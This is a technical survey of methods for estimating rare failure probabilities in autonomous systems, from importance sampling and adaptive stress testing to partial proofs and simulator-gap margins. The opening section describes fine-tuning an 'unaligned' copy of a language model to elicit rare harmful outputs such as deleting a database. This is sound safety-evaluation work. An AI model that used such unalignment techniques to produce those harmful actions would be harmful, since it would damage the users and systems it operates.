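A language model that operates a computer is also a controller. It reads the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. Even with the same instructions, it might complete a task a million times and then delete a database. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of such rare outputs. It makes a weaker version of the model, instead of taking one from the training history, by adjusting a copy until it produces the rare output often. The copy is then the proposal for importance sampling.

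The importance weights are easy to compute because both models give the exact probability of every token. But each token multiplies the weight by another factor, so importance sampling has the same problem with long texts as with disturbances that have many variables.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of one run's contribution into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{p^2}=\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}.$$

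Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. In the crosswind example with a single fault, half of the runs failed, so the first term was 1. The total was 5.4, so uneven amplification accounted for the other 4.4. With even amplification, a 10% error would have required 100 runs instead of 540.

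The training procedure is designed to keep both terms small. In each of 300 steps, the copy generates 128 texts. An optimiser then changes the copy's weights to make the wanted output more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the output in only a few ways, and if it is too strong, the output stays rare. The procedure therefore adjusts the penalty during training, strengthening it when the importance weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues warn that the copy may still never produce some of the failures.

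To check their estimates, they needed rare events with known probabilities. They mostly used the appearance of a particular rare word in a short text, because they could calculate its probability accurately from the original model's token probabilities. They required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. One test with GPT-2 Small (an old model with about 120 million parameters) used ten words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens. Meeting this standard took about 1,100 texts with the altered copy, compared with 92 million with naive Monte Carlo.

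Training the copy takes another 38,400 texts, which reduces the saving from a factor of 84,000 to about 2,300. Each training text also takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the overall saving in computing time was a factor of about 950. With texts of 10 tokens, the newer and larger Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 for the estimates themselves.

For common events, training the altered copy takes more computation than it saves. For example, three given words appear in a given order in about 2.6 texts per thousand. The altered copy could estimate this frequency with 96 texts instead of 1,156, but with training included, the method took about 59 times as much computation as naive Monte Carlo. It broke even at a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. If the words could appear in any order, the savings were smaller, because the copy had to cover every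 order.

This method needs access to the model's internals and a training signal that points to the failure. When the failure is a single word, the signal is obvious. For a deleted database, Yang and colleagues suggest using something that the failure requires, such as the delete command. A broad signal wastes some texts on harmless deletions, but a signal that covers only one of several delete commands could leave failures that use the others out of the estimate. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier method by Angell and colleagues cut the number of samples 10- to 20-fold for harmful answers that occur about once in 10,000, but it needed examples of harmful answers to start with.

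### A cheap model of the test results

A tester who has neither weaker versions of the controller nor access to its internals can use the test runs to build a surrogate model, which predicts the simulator's result for untried disturbances. Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues developed to combine the three testing tasks, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty for every point. The uncertainty is small near points that the tester has already simulated and grows with distance from them.

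In each round, the method picks three new disturbances to simulate:

1. One where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failure regions.
2. One near the predicted boundary between safe and failing disturbances, to locate that boundary more precisely.
3. One drawn at random from the predicted failure region, with likely disturbances coming up more often.

For the first two choices, the method prefers likely disturbances in the early rounds and gradually drops this preference. It needs only a pass or fail result from each run.

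Moss and colleagues use a problem with two separate square failure regions to show why a mixture is useful. After 90 runs, the full method had an average error of 3.6%. When they used all 90 runs on the predicted boundary, the error was 94%, because the method kept refining the edge of one region. Using every run for exploration gave an error of 4.4% but found far fewer failures.

Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, part of an aircraft landing system. The disturbance has two variables, the descent angle and the distance to the runway, and a failure means that the network does not detect the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, while naive Monte Carlo would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000 and had settled after a little over 400 runs. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 17,000 runs to measure a probability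 of this size to within 10%. They report that the method supplements the safety certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation regulator.

The estimate can settle on a wrong value, and the true value here is unknown. If the same disturbance always gives the same result, the method calculates the failure probability entirely from the surrogate, by averaging its predictions over a 500 × 500 grid. Importance weights can't correct a surrogate that wrongly labels a region safe, so the estimate would leave out a small failure region between the tested points.

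The method also becomes much harder to use with more variables. For the car-following test, a grid this fine would have about $3\times10^{40}$ points. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for such problems, but the surrogate would still have to learn the shape of the failure region from a limited number of runs. The computation needed to fit the surrogate grows as the cube of the number of runs.

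### A proposal that reacts during the run

Many disturbances arrive step by step, like the throttle changes in the car-following test. An ordinary proposal sets them all in advance. But whether a sudden slowdown is dangerous depends on how close the cars are at that moment, so a proposal that accounts for the current situation can do better.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to do this. At every step, the network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs a distribution for sampling the next disturbance. The training follows the cross-entropy method and uses techniques from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

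The researchers compared the new method with naive Monte Carlo on a controller that balances a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The controller fails about twice in 100,000 runs, by letting the pendulum fall to the left or to the right. The researchers gave each method 50,000 runs, including those for learning, and repeated each experiment ten times. The naive estimates were off by about 100% on average, as expected with about one failure per experiment. The best version of the new method, which trained two networks at once, was off by 10%. Judging by the published spread, naive Monte Carlo would need roughly 60 times as many runs to do as well. This comparison is rough because the reference value came from 5 million naive runs with about 100 failures, which makes it uncertain by about 10%.

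The reference value came from 5 million naive runs with about 100 failures, so it is uncertain by about 10% and the comparison is rough.

With only one network, the estimates were 51% too low on average and varied by just two percentage points between the ten repetitions, because the network learned to topple the pendulum to only one side. With two networks, each could specialise in one side, but this helps only if the tester trains enough networks to cover all the kinds of failure. Corso and colleagues also report that the method failed in early experiments when each step's disturbance had many variables.

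### Searching without measuring

Some methods look for failures without measuring the failure probability. *Adaptive stress testing* trains an adversary, a program that learns by trial and error, to choose the disturbance at every step. The adversary's score at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so likely disturbances score higher than unlikely ones, and it loses points if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the most likely failure gets the highest possible score.

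Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions between two or three planes and reported them to the developers. They also built a version of the search that runs two systems side by side and looks for situations in which the new one fails but the old one doesn't. This can show engineers what an update has made worse, but not whether the new system fails more often overall.

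An adversary that has found one good way to cause a failure gets no extra reward for finding a different one, so it tends to repeat the same one, a problem called *mode collapse*. An engineer who wants to fix faults then gets many failures that are near-copies of each other. The single pendulum network collapsed in the same way.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tries to produce the full variety of failures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a disturbance through a series of small corrections. The method first trains the model on 10,000 ordinary runs to generate disturbances that lead to a given safety score. It then uses the model to generate disturbances for more dangerous scores than most of those in the training data, simulates them, and retrains the model on the more dangerous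 runs collected so far. It repeats these steps until a large enough share of the new runs fail.

One of their tests is a simulated moon lander with noisy sensors, which misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Another is a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. The disturbance consists of 400 random numbers for the lander and 1,200 for the F-16. Each method had 100,000 runs to learn from. To measure the variety of the generated failures, the researchers collected 1,000 real failures with naive Monte Carlo and counted how many were similar to a generated one.

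| Test and method | Generated runs that fail | Real failures with a similar generated one |
|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Moon lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16, diffusion | 69% | 98% |

On the moon lander, adaptive stress testing looks better when only failures are counted, but it found almost none of their variety. The cross-entropy method found no failures there. Checking the variety took 2 billion naive runs of the lander, or 520 days of processor time, so testers usually can't do it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cars with noisy sensors. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two areas and too many of a rare kind.

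Delecki and colleagues don't estimate failure probabilities. To do so, a tester would need to compute importance weights, which require the density with which the diffusion model generates each disturbance.

### A test on a commercial truck

In July 2026, researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, which compares both search methods on a self-driving truck's planning software. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, while random noise distorts the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. Naive Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the car-following test, crashed in 40% of runs in the same comparison.

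Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling were each given 1,000 training runs and then tested on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of those 300 runs, while diffusion-based failure sampling caused only nine collisions. But the nine collisions were more varied and involved much more likely noise. The average logarithm of the noise's probability density was about −1,490, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. That is a factor of about $10^{599}$, although the totals cover only the time up to each collision and so aren't exactly comparable. Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, but it didn't do so here. For example, its noise first shifted the other vehicle to the right, which served no purpose, and then to the left, which caused the crash.

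A collision also doesn't always mean the software made a mistake. In four of the nine diffusion collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

The 94.6% measures how well the adversary learned to cause crashes, and the noise is the worst that the sensor requirements allow, so none of these numbers is a failure probability. Real sensors should do better. The 2,000 naive runs produced no crashes, which supports only a weak claim: at 95% confidence, the truck crashes in fewer than 0.15% of such encounters under this noise.

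### When a search finds nothing

If adaptive stress testing had also found no collisions with the truck, engineers would have been encouraged, but they couldn't have used the result to put an upper limit on the failure probability. To certify a limit, a tester has to know how likely the test was to expose a controller that exceeds it. With naive Monte Carlo, that chance depends only on the failure probability and the number of runs, but with a learned search it also depends on whether the failures lie in the region being searched.

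For the humanoid, the poses that the predictor rates as most dangerous lead to a fall about once in 33 runs. A controller with the same weakness would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing 1,000 such runs without a fall, so that result would be excellent evidence that engineers had fixed the weakness. It would be almost no evidence about poses that the predictor rates as safe.

This happened in the DeepMind experiments. Besides the predictor, the researchers tried a simpler search that reruns every starting condition in which the controller failed during training. For a typical humanoid, it found a fall after about 10,000 runs. For one of the five humanoids, it reran every condition without finding a fall, because the controller had learned to handle all those poses. That controller still fell from other poses, and the researchers had to go back to naive Monte Carlo to find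 them.

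## Proving part of the input space safe and sampling the rest

A learned search reveals little about disturbances outside the region it searches. A mathematical proof can rule out failures in a whole region, so the tester needs simulator runs only for the rest. If a proof covers all but one in 10,000 of the disturbances a car will meet, certifying a failure probability below one in a billion takes 300,000 runs instead of 3 billion. Tools can already combine proof and sampling this way for small programs with whole-number inputs. For controllers that use a camera, proofs currently work only with tiny images and small networks, and can take a thousand GPU-hours.

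### How a partial proof lowers the count

Suppose engineers could prove that the automated car in the car-following test never crashes as long as each of the lead driver's 15 throttle changes stays within 4.5 standard deviations. About one run in 10,000 has a larger change. Let $w$ be the probability of such a run and $p_R$ the share of these runs that crash. Only these runs can crash, so the overall crash probability is $p=w\,p_R$.

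To show that $p$ is below a limit $\tau$, the tester now has to show only that $p_R$ is below $\tau/w$. By the rule of three, this takes

$$n\approx\frac{3}{\tau/w}=\frac{3w}{\tau}$$

clean runs, all with disturbances from the unproved region. Ray and Thakkar make this calculation for a limit of one in a billion:

| Probability that the proof leaves open ($w$) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
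| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

In the last row, the controller meets the limit even if every disturbance in the unproved region makes it fail. Measuring a failure probability also takes fewer runs, by the same factor. When $w$ is one in 10,000, measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes 10 million runs instead of 100 billion.

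The lower bound for black-box testers doesn't rule out this approach, because the safety proof uses the controller's equations. The bound still applies inside the unproved region, where any search can miss a failure.

The tester can get disturbances from that region by drawing from the operating distribution and discarding every draw that the proof covers. In the example, the tester discards about 9,999 draws for each one kept, but drawing 15 random numbers takes almost no time and requires no simulator queries.

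A proof that covers nearly the whole input space is hard to find. No valid proof can cover a failure, so $w$ is never smaller than $p$. For the real car-following controller, the claim about 4.5 standard deviations is false, because a few modest throttle reductions in a row can cause a crash. A correct proof would have to leave out all such sequences. The tester also has to know $w$. If large throttle changes are ten times as common in practice as in the assumed operating distribution, the true limit on $p$ is ten times as high as the certified one.

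### Dividing a program by its branches

Ray and Thakkar built DiSE, a tool that combines proof and sampling for ordinary software. They explain it with a small safety monitor that takes a whole number $x$. The monitor works correctly if $x$ is below 50, which is true of 99.43% of inputs. When $x$ is 50 or more, it fails if $x$ also meets some complicated condition.

Neither proof nor sampling works well alone here. The condition may be too hard for a proof tool, for example if it depends on the remainder of a quadratic expression. Random sampling wastes most of its runs on inputs below 50. DiSE proceeds as follows:

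1. Treat all inputs as one open region. Run the program on a small random sample and record which branches each run takes.
2. Split the region at one of the recorded branch conditions, here into $x<50$ and $x\ge50$.
3. Ask a solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, whether any input in the region takes a different path from the recorded runs. If none does, and the solver can also prove that this path always gives the same result, close the region. Its exact probability follows from the input distribution.
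4. If the solver can't settle a region, run the program on inputs drawn only from that region.
5. Keep splitting or sampling, choosing whichever promises the larger reduction in error for its cost, until the total error is small enough.

In the example, one solver call proves the region below 50 safe, and that region holds 99.43% of the probability. By Ray and Thakkar's figures, each run above 50 is then 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input, which would nearly always fall in the region already proved safe.

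The total error has two parts. Let $w_i$ be the probability of region $i$ and $W_i$ the margin of error for the share of failures inside it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sum_{\text{open, sampled}}w_iW_i+\sum_{\text{open, not sampled}}w_i.$$

Closed regions add nothing to the error. In an open region without samples, the share of failures could be anything from 0 to 1, so the region's whole probability counts as error. Sampling the region replaces this error with a smaller term, which shrinks as runs accumulate. The sampling margins come from confidence sequences, so DiSE can stop at any time. DiSE divides $\delta$ among a maximum number of regions set in advance, so the guarantee holds for all of them together.

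Before DiSE samples above 50, the monitor's total error is 0.0057. To reduce it to 0.001, DiSE only needs to estimate the share of failures above 50 to within 0.001/0.0057, or about 17 percentage points. Even with Hoeffding's inequality, that takes only about 60 runs. DiSE needs somewhat more because its margins have to hold at every stopping time.

### What DiSE has saved so far

The savings for a limit of one in a billion were calculated, not measured in an experiment. In one experiment, a program flagged loads of 5,000 or more, which made up 0.67% of its inputs, and the task was to decide whether this share was above or below a given limit. DiSE took about 520 runs, however close the limit was to the true share. Naive Monte Carlo couldn't decide within 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true share. The program is a favourable case for DiSE because its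 condition is a single comparison that a solver can settle exactly.

The results were more mixed on 126 programs from a software-verification contest, with 2,000 runs allowed for each. DiSE determined the probability exactly for 59 programs, a method using only the solver did so for 51, and naive Monte Carlo did so for none. But DiSE's error margin was smaller than naive Monte Carlo's on only 64 of the 126 programs, and its median margin was 0.003, six times as large as naive Monte Carlo's. Naive Monte Carlo did well on the many programs with probabilities near zero. In a separate test, it needed fewer runs than DiSE when the probability was above about one in a hundred.

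Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and removed those that the tool couldn't process or that had no inputs to vary, which left the 126. DiSE requires a deterministic program, one that always gives the same result for the same input, although a tester can include a random seed among the inputs. The inputs must be independent whole numbers from a finite range, with a known distribution. The solver handles only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants.

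The car-following controller breaks several of these rules, since its formula uses decimals, division and a square root. Whether it crashes also depends on a combination of several throttle changes, and DiSE can draw inputs directly from a region only if each condition concerns a single input. Otherwise it has to use slower methods.

These restrictions come from the tool. The error formula holds for any correct method of closing regions, but a version for neural networks would need a different way of dividing the inputs. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on, so every unit is a branch. A network with 1,000 such units can have up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of branches, and a proof tool has to handle huge numbers of them at once.

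### Certificates learned from samples

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier certificate*. This is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. Let $f(x,d)$ be the state one time step after $x$ under disturbance $d$. The engineers have to show that, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$h(f(x,d))\ge\gamma\,h(x)\quad\text{for every safe }x\text{ and every possible }d.$$

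If $x$ is safe, the right-hand side is not negative, so the next state is safe too. Repeating the argument shows that the machine stays safe forever. But checking the inequality for every state and disturbance normally requires the equations for $f$.

When those equations are unknown, a tester can try to learn the certificate from data, as Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) do in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their simplest method draws $N$ random safe states, simulates one time step from each under a random disturbance, and fits $h$ so that the inequality holds for all the samples. If the fit succeeds, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the safe states have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of being safe one step later. The method needs

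$$N\ge\frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+m+1\right)$$

samples, where $m$ is the number of adjustable coefficients in $h$. With both shares at 95% and $\delta$ at one in a million, this is 15,053 samples for a system with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven. The formula doesn't mention the number of variables, but in these experiments $m$ doubles with each one.

Counting failures gives the same guarantee with fewer samples. The method sets $h$ to −1 in unsafe states and allows it to be zero in all safe ones. That choice satisfies the inequality whenever every sampled step ends safely. If one step ends in an unsafe state, no choice of coefficients satisfies it. So the fit succeeds exactly when there are no failures in the sample, and the certificate provides no information beyond the failure count. By the zero-failure formula, about 5,500 samples without a failure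 are enough to show that the average failure probability over all safe states is below 0.25%, whatever the number of variables. If more than 5% of those states had a failure probability above 5%, the average would be higher than 0.25%.

The guarantee is also weak because it covers only one time step. A machine that stayed safe with 95% probability at each step would have less than an even chance of staying safe for 14 steps. Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step, but it may not hold in 5% of the safe set's volume, and the machine might spend much of its time there.

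Dividing a run into steps also leaves the total simulated time unchanged because each step, like a shorter run, needs a proportionally stricter limit.

Another method in the paper gives a separate guarantee for each state $x$. It uses a function $h$ that is at least 0 in safe states and at least 1 in unsafe ones, and rises by at most $\lambda$ per step on average. The probability of being unsafe one step after $x$ is then at most $h(x)+\lambda$. Wu and colleagues tried this on a learned car-following controller in the driving simulator CARLA. The car counted as safe if the gap stayed between 5 and 15 metres and the speeds differed by at most 20 km/h, while the lead car's speed varied at random between 45 and 75 km/h. The two methods that require every sampled step to end safely gave no guarantee. The per-state method did, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe for one step averaged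 only 84% and did not exceed 94% in any state.

A guarantee over a longer period requires the inequality to hold in every state, not just most. Samples can't establish this without a smoothness assumption, here a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the machine's next state can change as its current state changes. This constant is usually unknown for a black box, and an estimate from samples can miss the states where the change is fastest. Wu and colleagues consider longer guarantees generally infeasible without knowledge of this kind.

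Much more is possible when the equations are known and only the distribution of disturbances is unknown. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, 2026) uses samples of the disturbance to certify safety over a fixed number of steps. In November, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) extended this to unlimited time. The method first computes a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the machine out of, then uses samples to certify that the machine is likely to reach this set without failing on the way.

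Wu and colleagues also prove that without such a set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. If from every state some possible sequence of braking by the lead car can cause a crash, the following car will eventually crash, however rare those sequences are. Its failure probability per run may still be low enough for approval, but the tester has to measure or bound that probability another way.

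### A verified controller that fails

A correct proof may give little information about slightly different conditions, as the mountain-car controller from the splitting tests shows. The controller has two layers of 16 units and only 337 parameters. The proof, by Ivanov and colleagues, covers every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4, but only for a car that starts at rest. Their method computes, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every state the car can reach.

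Sinha and colleagues added a random starting velocity with a standard deviation of 0.01, about as much as the car's engine can add in seven steps at full power. Their figure of 16 failures per million comes from 50 million naive runs, about 800 of which failed, so it is accurate to within about 4%.

The proof is still correct, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs. A velocity drawn from a bell curve is practically never exactly zero, so the proof covers none of the new operating distribution and $w$ is 1. A proof for all velocities within three standard deviations would reduce $w$ to 0.27%. Certifying a limit of one in 10,000 would then take 81 clean runs instead of 30,000. But such a proof may not exist, because some failures may lie within that range.

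### Controllers that see through a camera

The mountain-car network receives just two numbers, position and velocity. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that proof tools have made substantial progress with inputs of this kind. The controllers they verify are usually small, with only a few layers. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies of whole control loops deal directly with camera images.

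To follow a camera-based controller through a run, a proof tool needs a formula for the image the camera produces in each state. Researchers therefore train a neural network to generate the image and use that network in place of the camera. The network in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* generates only one image for each state, which makes the proof easier but leaves out changes in light and weather.

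Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) include some of this variation in a newer image model, described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Besides the state, their network takes a few physical quantities such as lighting, each with a fixed range, and the proof has to cover every combination. They tested an emergency-braking system whose camera images have only 32 × 32 pixels, far fewer than a real car's camera produces. As in the braking test described at the start, 10,000 cells cover the starting distances and speeds. Their procedure first simulates many runs from each cell to look for failures, and tries to prove a cell safe only if it finds none.

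They first applied the procedure to greyscale images drawn by an older image model. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours. In the same time, the fast driving simulator described earlier, which has no camera, could complete about 117 million runs, enough to certify a limit of about one in 39 million.

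If all the starting states were equally likely, the greyscale proof would leave $w$ at 35% and reduce the number of runs by a factor of only about three. The saving would be much larger if real emergencies rarely began in the unproved cells, but Akinwande and colleagues don't estimate how often emergencies begin there.

With colour images from the new model, the procedure decided just over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and the researchers expect the whole job to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

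Larger networks are much harder to verify. For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance from the image. The original has 1.73 million parameters and uses attention, a technique common in modern neural networks. The replacement is a simpler network with 98,000 parameters. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network, 55 with an attention network of about the same size, and only 10 with the original. However, the simpler network's distance estimates are off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the original.

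All these proofs cover only the images that the learned model can generate. Akinwande and colleagues trained their model on images from a simulator and compared its output with other simulated images, but they did not prove that a real camera would produce only images the model can generate.

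## When the simulator differs from the world

All the methods so far, including proof, determine how a controller behaves in a simulator or a mathematical model. More queries bring the estimate closer to the simulated failure probability, which may be far from the real one. Real trials can measure the difference. In one study of automated driving, combining 138 real drives with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. But that study measured an average distance, not the probability of a failure. A tester still needs about $3/p$ real trials to rule out a failure that occurs with probability $p$ in the real world and that the simulator misses.

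### Two errors that add up

Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the failure probability in actual use, $p_{\text{sim}}$ the failure probability in the simulator, and $\hat p$ the tester's estimate. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}-\hat p=(p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}})+(p_{\text{sim}}-\hat p).$$

The first bracket is the simulator error and the second is the sampling error. Only the sampling error shrinks as the tester makes more queries.

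Suppose a car crashes in one simulated run in 10 million, but the simulator omits black ice, which in reality causes a crash in one run in 100,000. The real crash probability is then about 101 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the simulated probability. A billion queries estimate the simulated probability with a standard error of about 10%. 100 billion queries reduce the standard error to about 1%, which leaves the real probability about 10,000 standard errors above the estimate.

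A shorter test would have done less harm, because after 100,000 runs without a crash, the tester could claim only that the car crashes in fewer than 3 runs in 100,000, which happens to be true.

### Wrong physics and wrong odds

A simulator can predict the wrong outcome of a disturbance because its physics or sensors are inaccurate. It can also draw disturbances from a distribution that doesn't match real operating conditions. For example, engineers had proved the mountain-car controller safe for a car starting at rest, but it failed when the starting speed varied slightly, although the physics stayed the same.

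In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list lighting, textures and friction among the things that simulators get wrong, and note that learned robot controllers can be sensitive to them. Testers who don't know how noisy a real sensor is can simulate a range of noise levels. Katz and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a controller balances using camera images. They varied the errors in the measured angle and speed over a 21 × 21 grid, and counted a combination as safe if the pendulum tipped past 45 degrees in fewer than 10% of runs. Simulating every combination 10,000 times took 4.4 million runs, but with a statistical model that shares information between neighbouring combinations, they found most of the safe ones in 5,000. Engineers can then use sensor recordings to check whether the real sensor's errors fall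 in the safe range, without having to crash anything. However, the simulated errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, whereas low sun might push a real camera's errors in the same direction for several seconds.

Errors in the operating distribution matter most when failures are rare. The table shows what happens in the crosswind example, at different thresholds, if the spread of real gusts is 10% larger than the tester assumed.

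| Failure probability with the assumed spread | With a 10% larger spread | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 in 10 | 1.2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 2.5 times |
| 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 8 times |
| 1 in a billion | 25 in a billion | 25 times |

A thousand recorded gusts are enough to measure the spread to within about 2%, but they show very little about the shape of the tail. Suppose one gust in 10,000 comes from a storm in which the spread is three times as large. These storms raise the failure probability from one in a million to almost seven in a million, but there is a 90% chance that the thousand recordings include no storm gusts.

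Importance sampling depends heavily on this unseen tail. With the proposal centred at 4.75, half of the simulated gusts are stronger than anything the tester is likely to have recorded, and their weights come from the assumed distribution. If the true spread is 10% larger, the weight at 4.75 is about six times too small. Naive Monte Carlo has the same simulator error, but 540 runs without a failure support only the claim that the car fails less than once in 180 runs, whereas a tester using importance sampling reports a failure rate of one in a million, give or take 10%.

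Importance sampling makes it easy to try other assumptions. The tester can reuse the 540 runs, recompute their weights for the larger spread, and estimate the new failure probability to within about 9% without another query.

Traffic models learned from recorded driving have the same weakness, and it is harder to see. In the highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues, neural networks trained on such recordings drove the other cars. Suppose real drivers cut across two lanes to reach an exit once in 10,000 hours. A thousand hours of recordings will probably contain no example, so the trained network might do this far too often or never. The sampler then adjusts the network to make dangerous driving more common, which takes the simulated drivers further from the recordings. Some of the resulting crashes may involve behaviour that no human driver would show, and some real kinds of crash may never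 occur in the simulation. Badithela and colleagues, including O'Kelly, say that guarantees from such simulations can be biased because the real distribution is hard to model.

### The worst nearby distribution

A tester who doubts the operating distribution can look for the highest failure probability among all distributions close to it. The result depends on how closeness is defined. If the real and assumed probabilities of any set of disturbances differ by at most $\epsilon$, the real failure probability is at most $p+\epsilon$. Certifying a limit of one in a million this way requires an $\epsilon$ below one in a million, and no realistic set of recordings can establish that without further assumptions.

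Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real distribution from the assumed one. If it is at most $r$, the highest possible failure probability is the value $p'>p$ that satisfies

$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}=r.$$

The gust distribution with the 10% larger spread has a divergence of 0.0097. For an assumed failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives a worst case of 1.5 in 1,000, almost 200 times the actual failure probability under the larger spread. The formula's figure is so much higher because it has to allow for the worst distribution, which takes a little probability from harmless gusts and puts it all on dangerous ones.

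The tester can exclude such cases by limiting the set to bell curves with a spread up to 10% larger. The worst case is then 8 in a million, but this set also excludes the storms. A worst-case analysis is therefore only as reliable as the tester's reasons for choosing the set.

### Measuring the gap and adding a margin

When the simulator's physics may be wrong, the tester can compare the simulator with the real machine and add the largest difference as a margin. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). Their simulator treated each robot as a point that moves forward and turns. They sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and compared where it went next with the simulator's prediction.

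The margin for the wheeled robots is the largest of 600 differences between the simulator and the world. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of new differences will be smaller. A larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, with 100 observations, the formula gives only 97%.

The researchers then added a random error of up to this size to every simulated step, and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated tasks. On the real machines, these controllers succeeded in all 40 tests with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. On their own, these tests show only that the failure probability is below 7% for the wheeled robots and below 26% for the four-legged one.

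The 99.5% applies only to a single step, like the one-step safety certificates described earlier. Over a run of 200 independent steps, the chance of exceeding the margin at least once could be as high as 63%. The simulated errors also point in random directions, so they tend to cancel out, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel might always drift to the left.

Comparing whole runs avoids both problems. Suppose the real safety score is at most $\Delta$ worse than the simulated one, except in a share $\eta$ of runs. Then

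$$p_{\text{real}}\le\Pr[S_{\text{sim}}(X)<\tau+\Delta]+\eta.$$

In the car-following test, if the real gap between the cars is at most 2 metres smaller than the simulated one, the tester counts every simulated run with a gap below 2 metres as a failure. The tester can estimate the first term to any precision with simulator queries, but needs real trials to bound $\eta$.

The margin subtracted for the gap between simulator and system can use up most of the safety score. In *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021) tested a self-balancing Segway whose score was 0.95 radians minus its largest tilt. In the simulator, the average score was at least 0.46 from every starting position. Subtracting 0.38 for the gap and 0.08 for variation between runs left a guaranteed score of zero, the minimum for safety. This method took 128 tests of the system, while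 testing the system directly took 385 but guaranteed a score of 0.31. The "real" system was a noisier version of the same simulator. The guarantee concerns an average score adjusted for its variation, so it doesn't bound the failure probability.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Instead of allowing for the largest difference, a tester can estimate the average difference and correct for it. The tester runs the same $n$ scenes in reality and in the simulator, and another $k$ scenes in the simulator only. Let $F_i$ and $G_i$ be the real and simulated results for a paired scene, and $G'_j$ the result for a scene that was only simulated. The corrected estimate is

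$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k G'_j.$$

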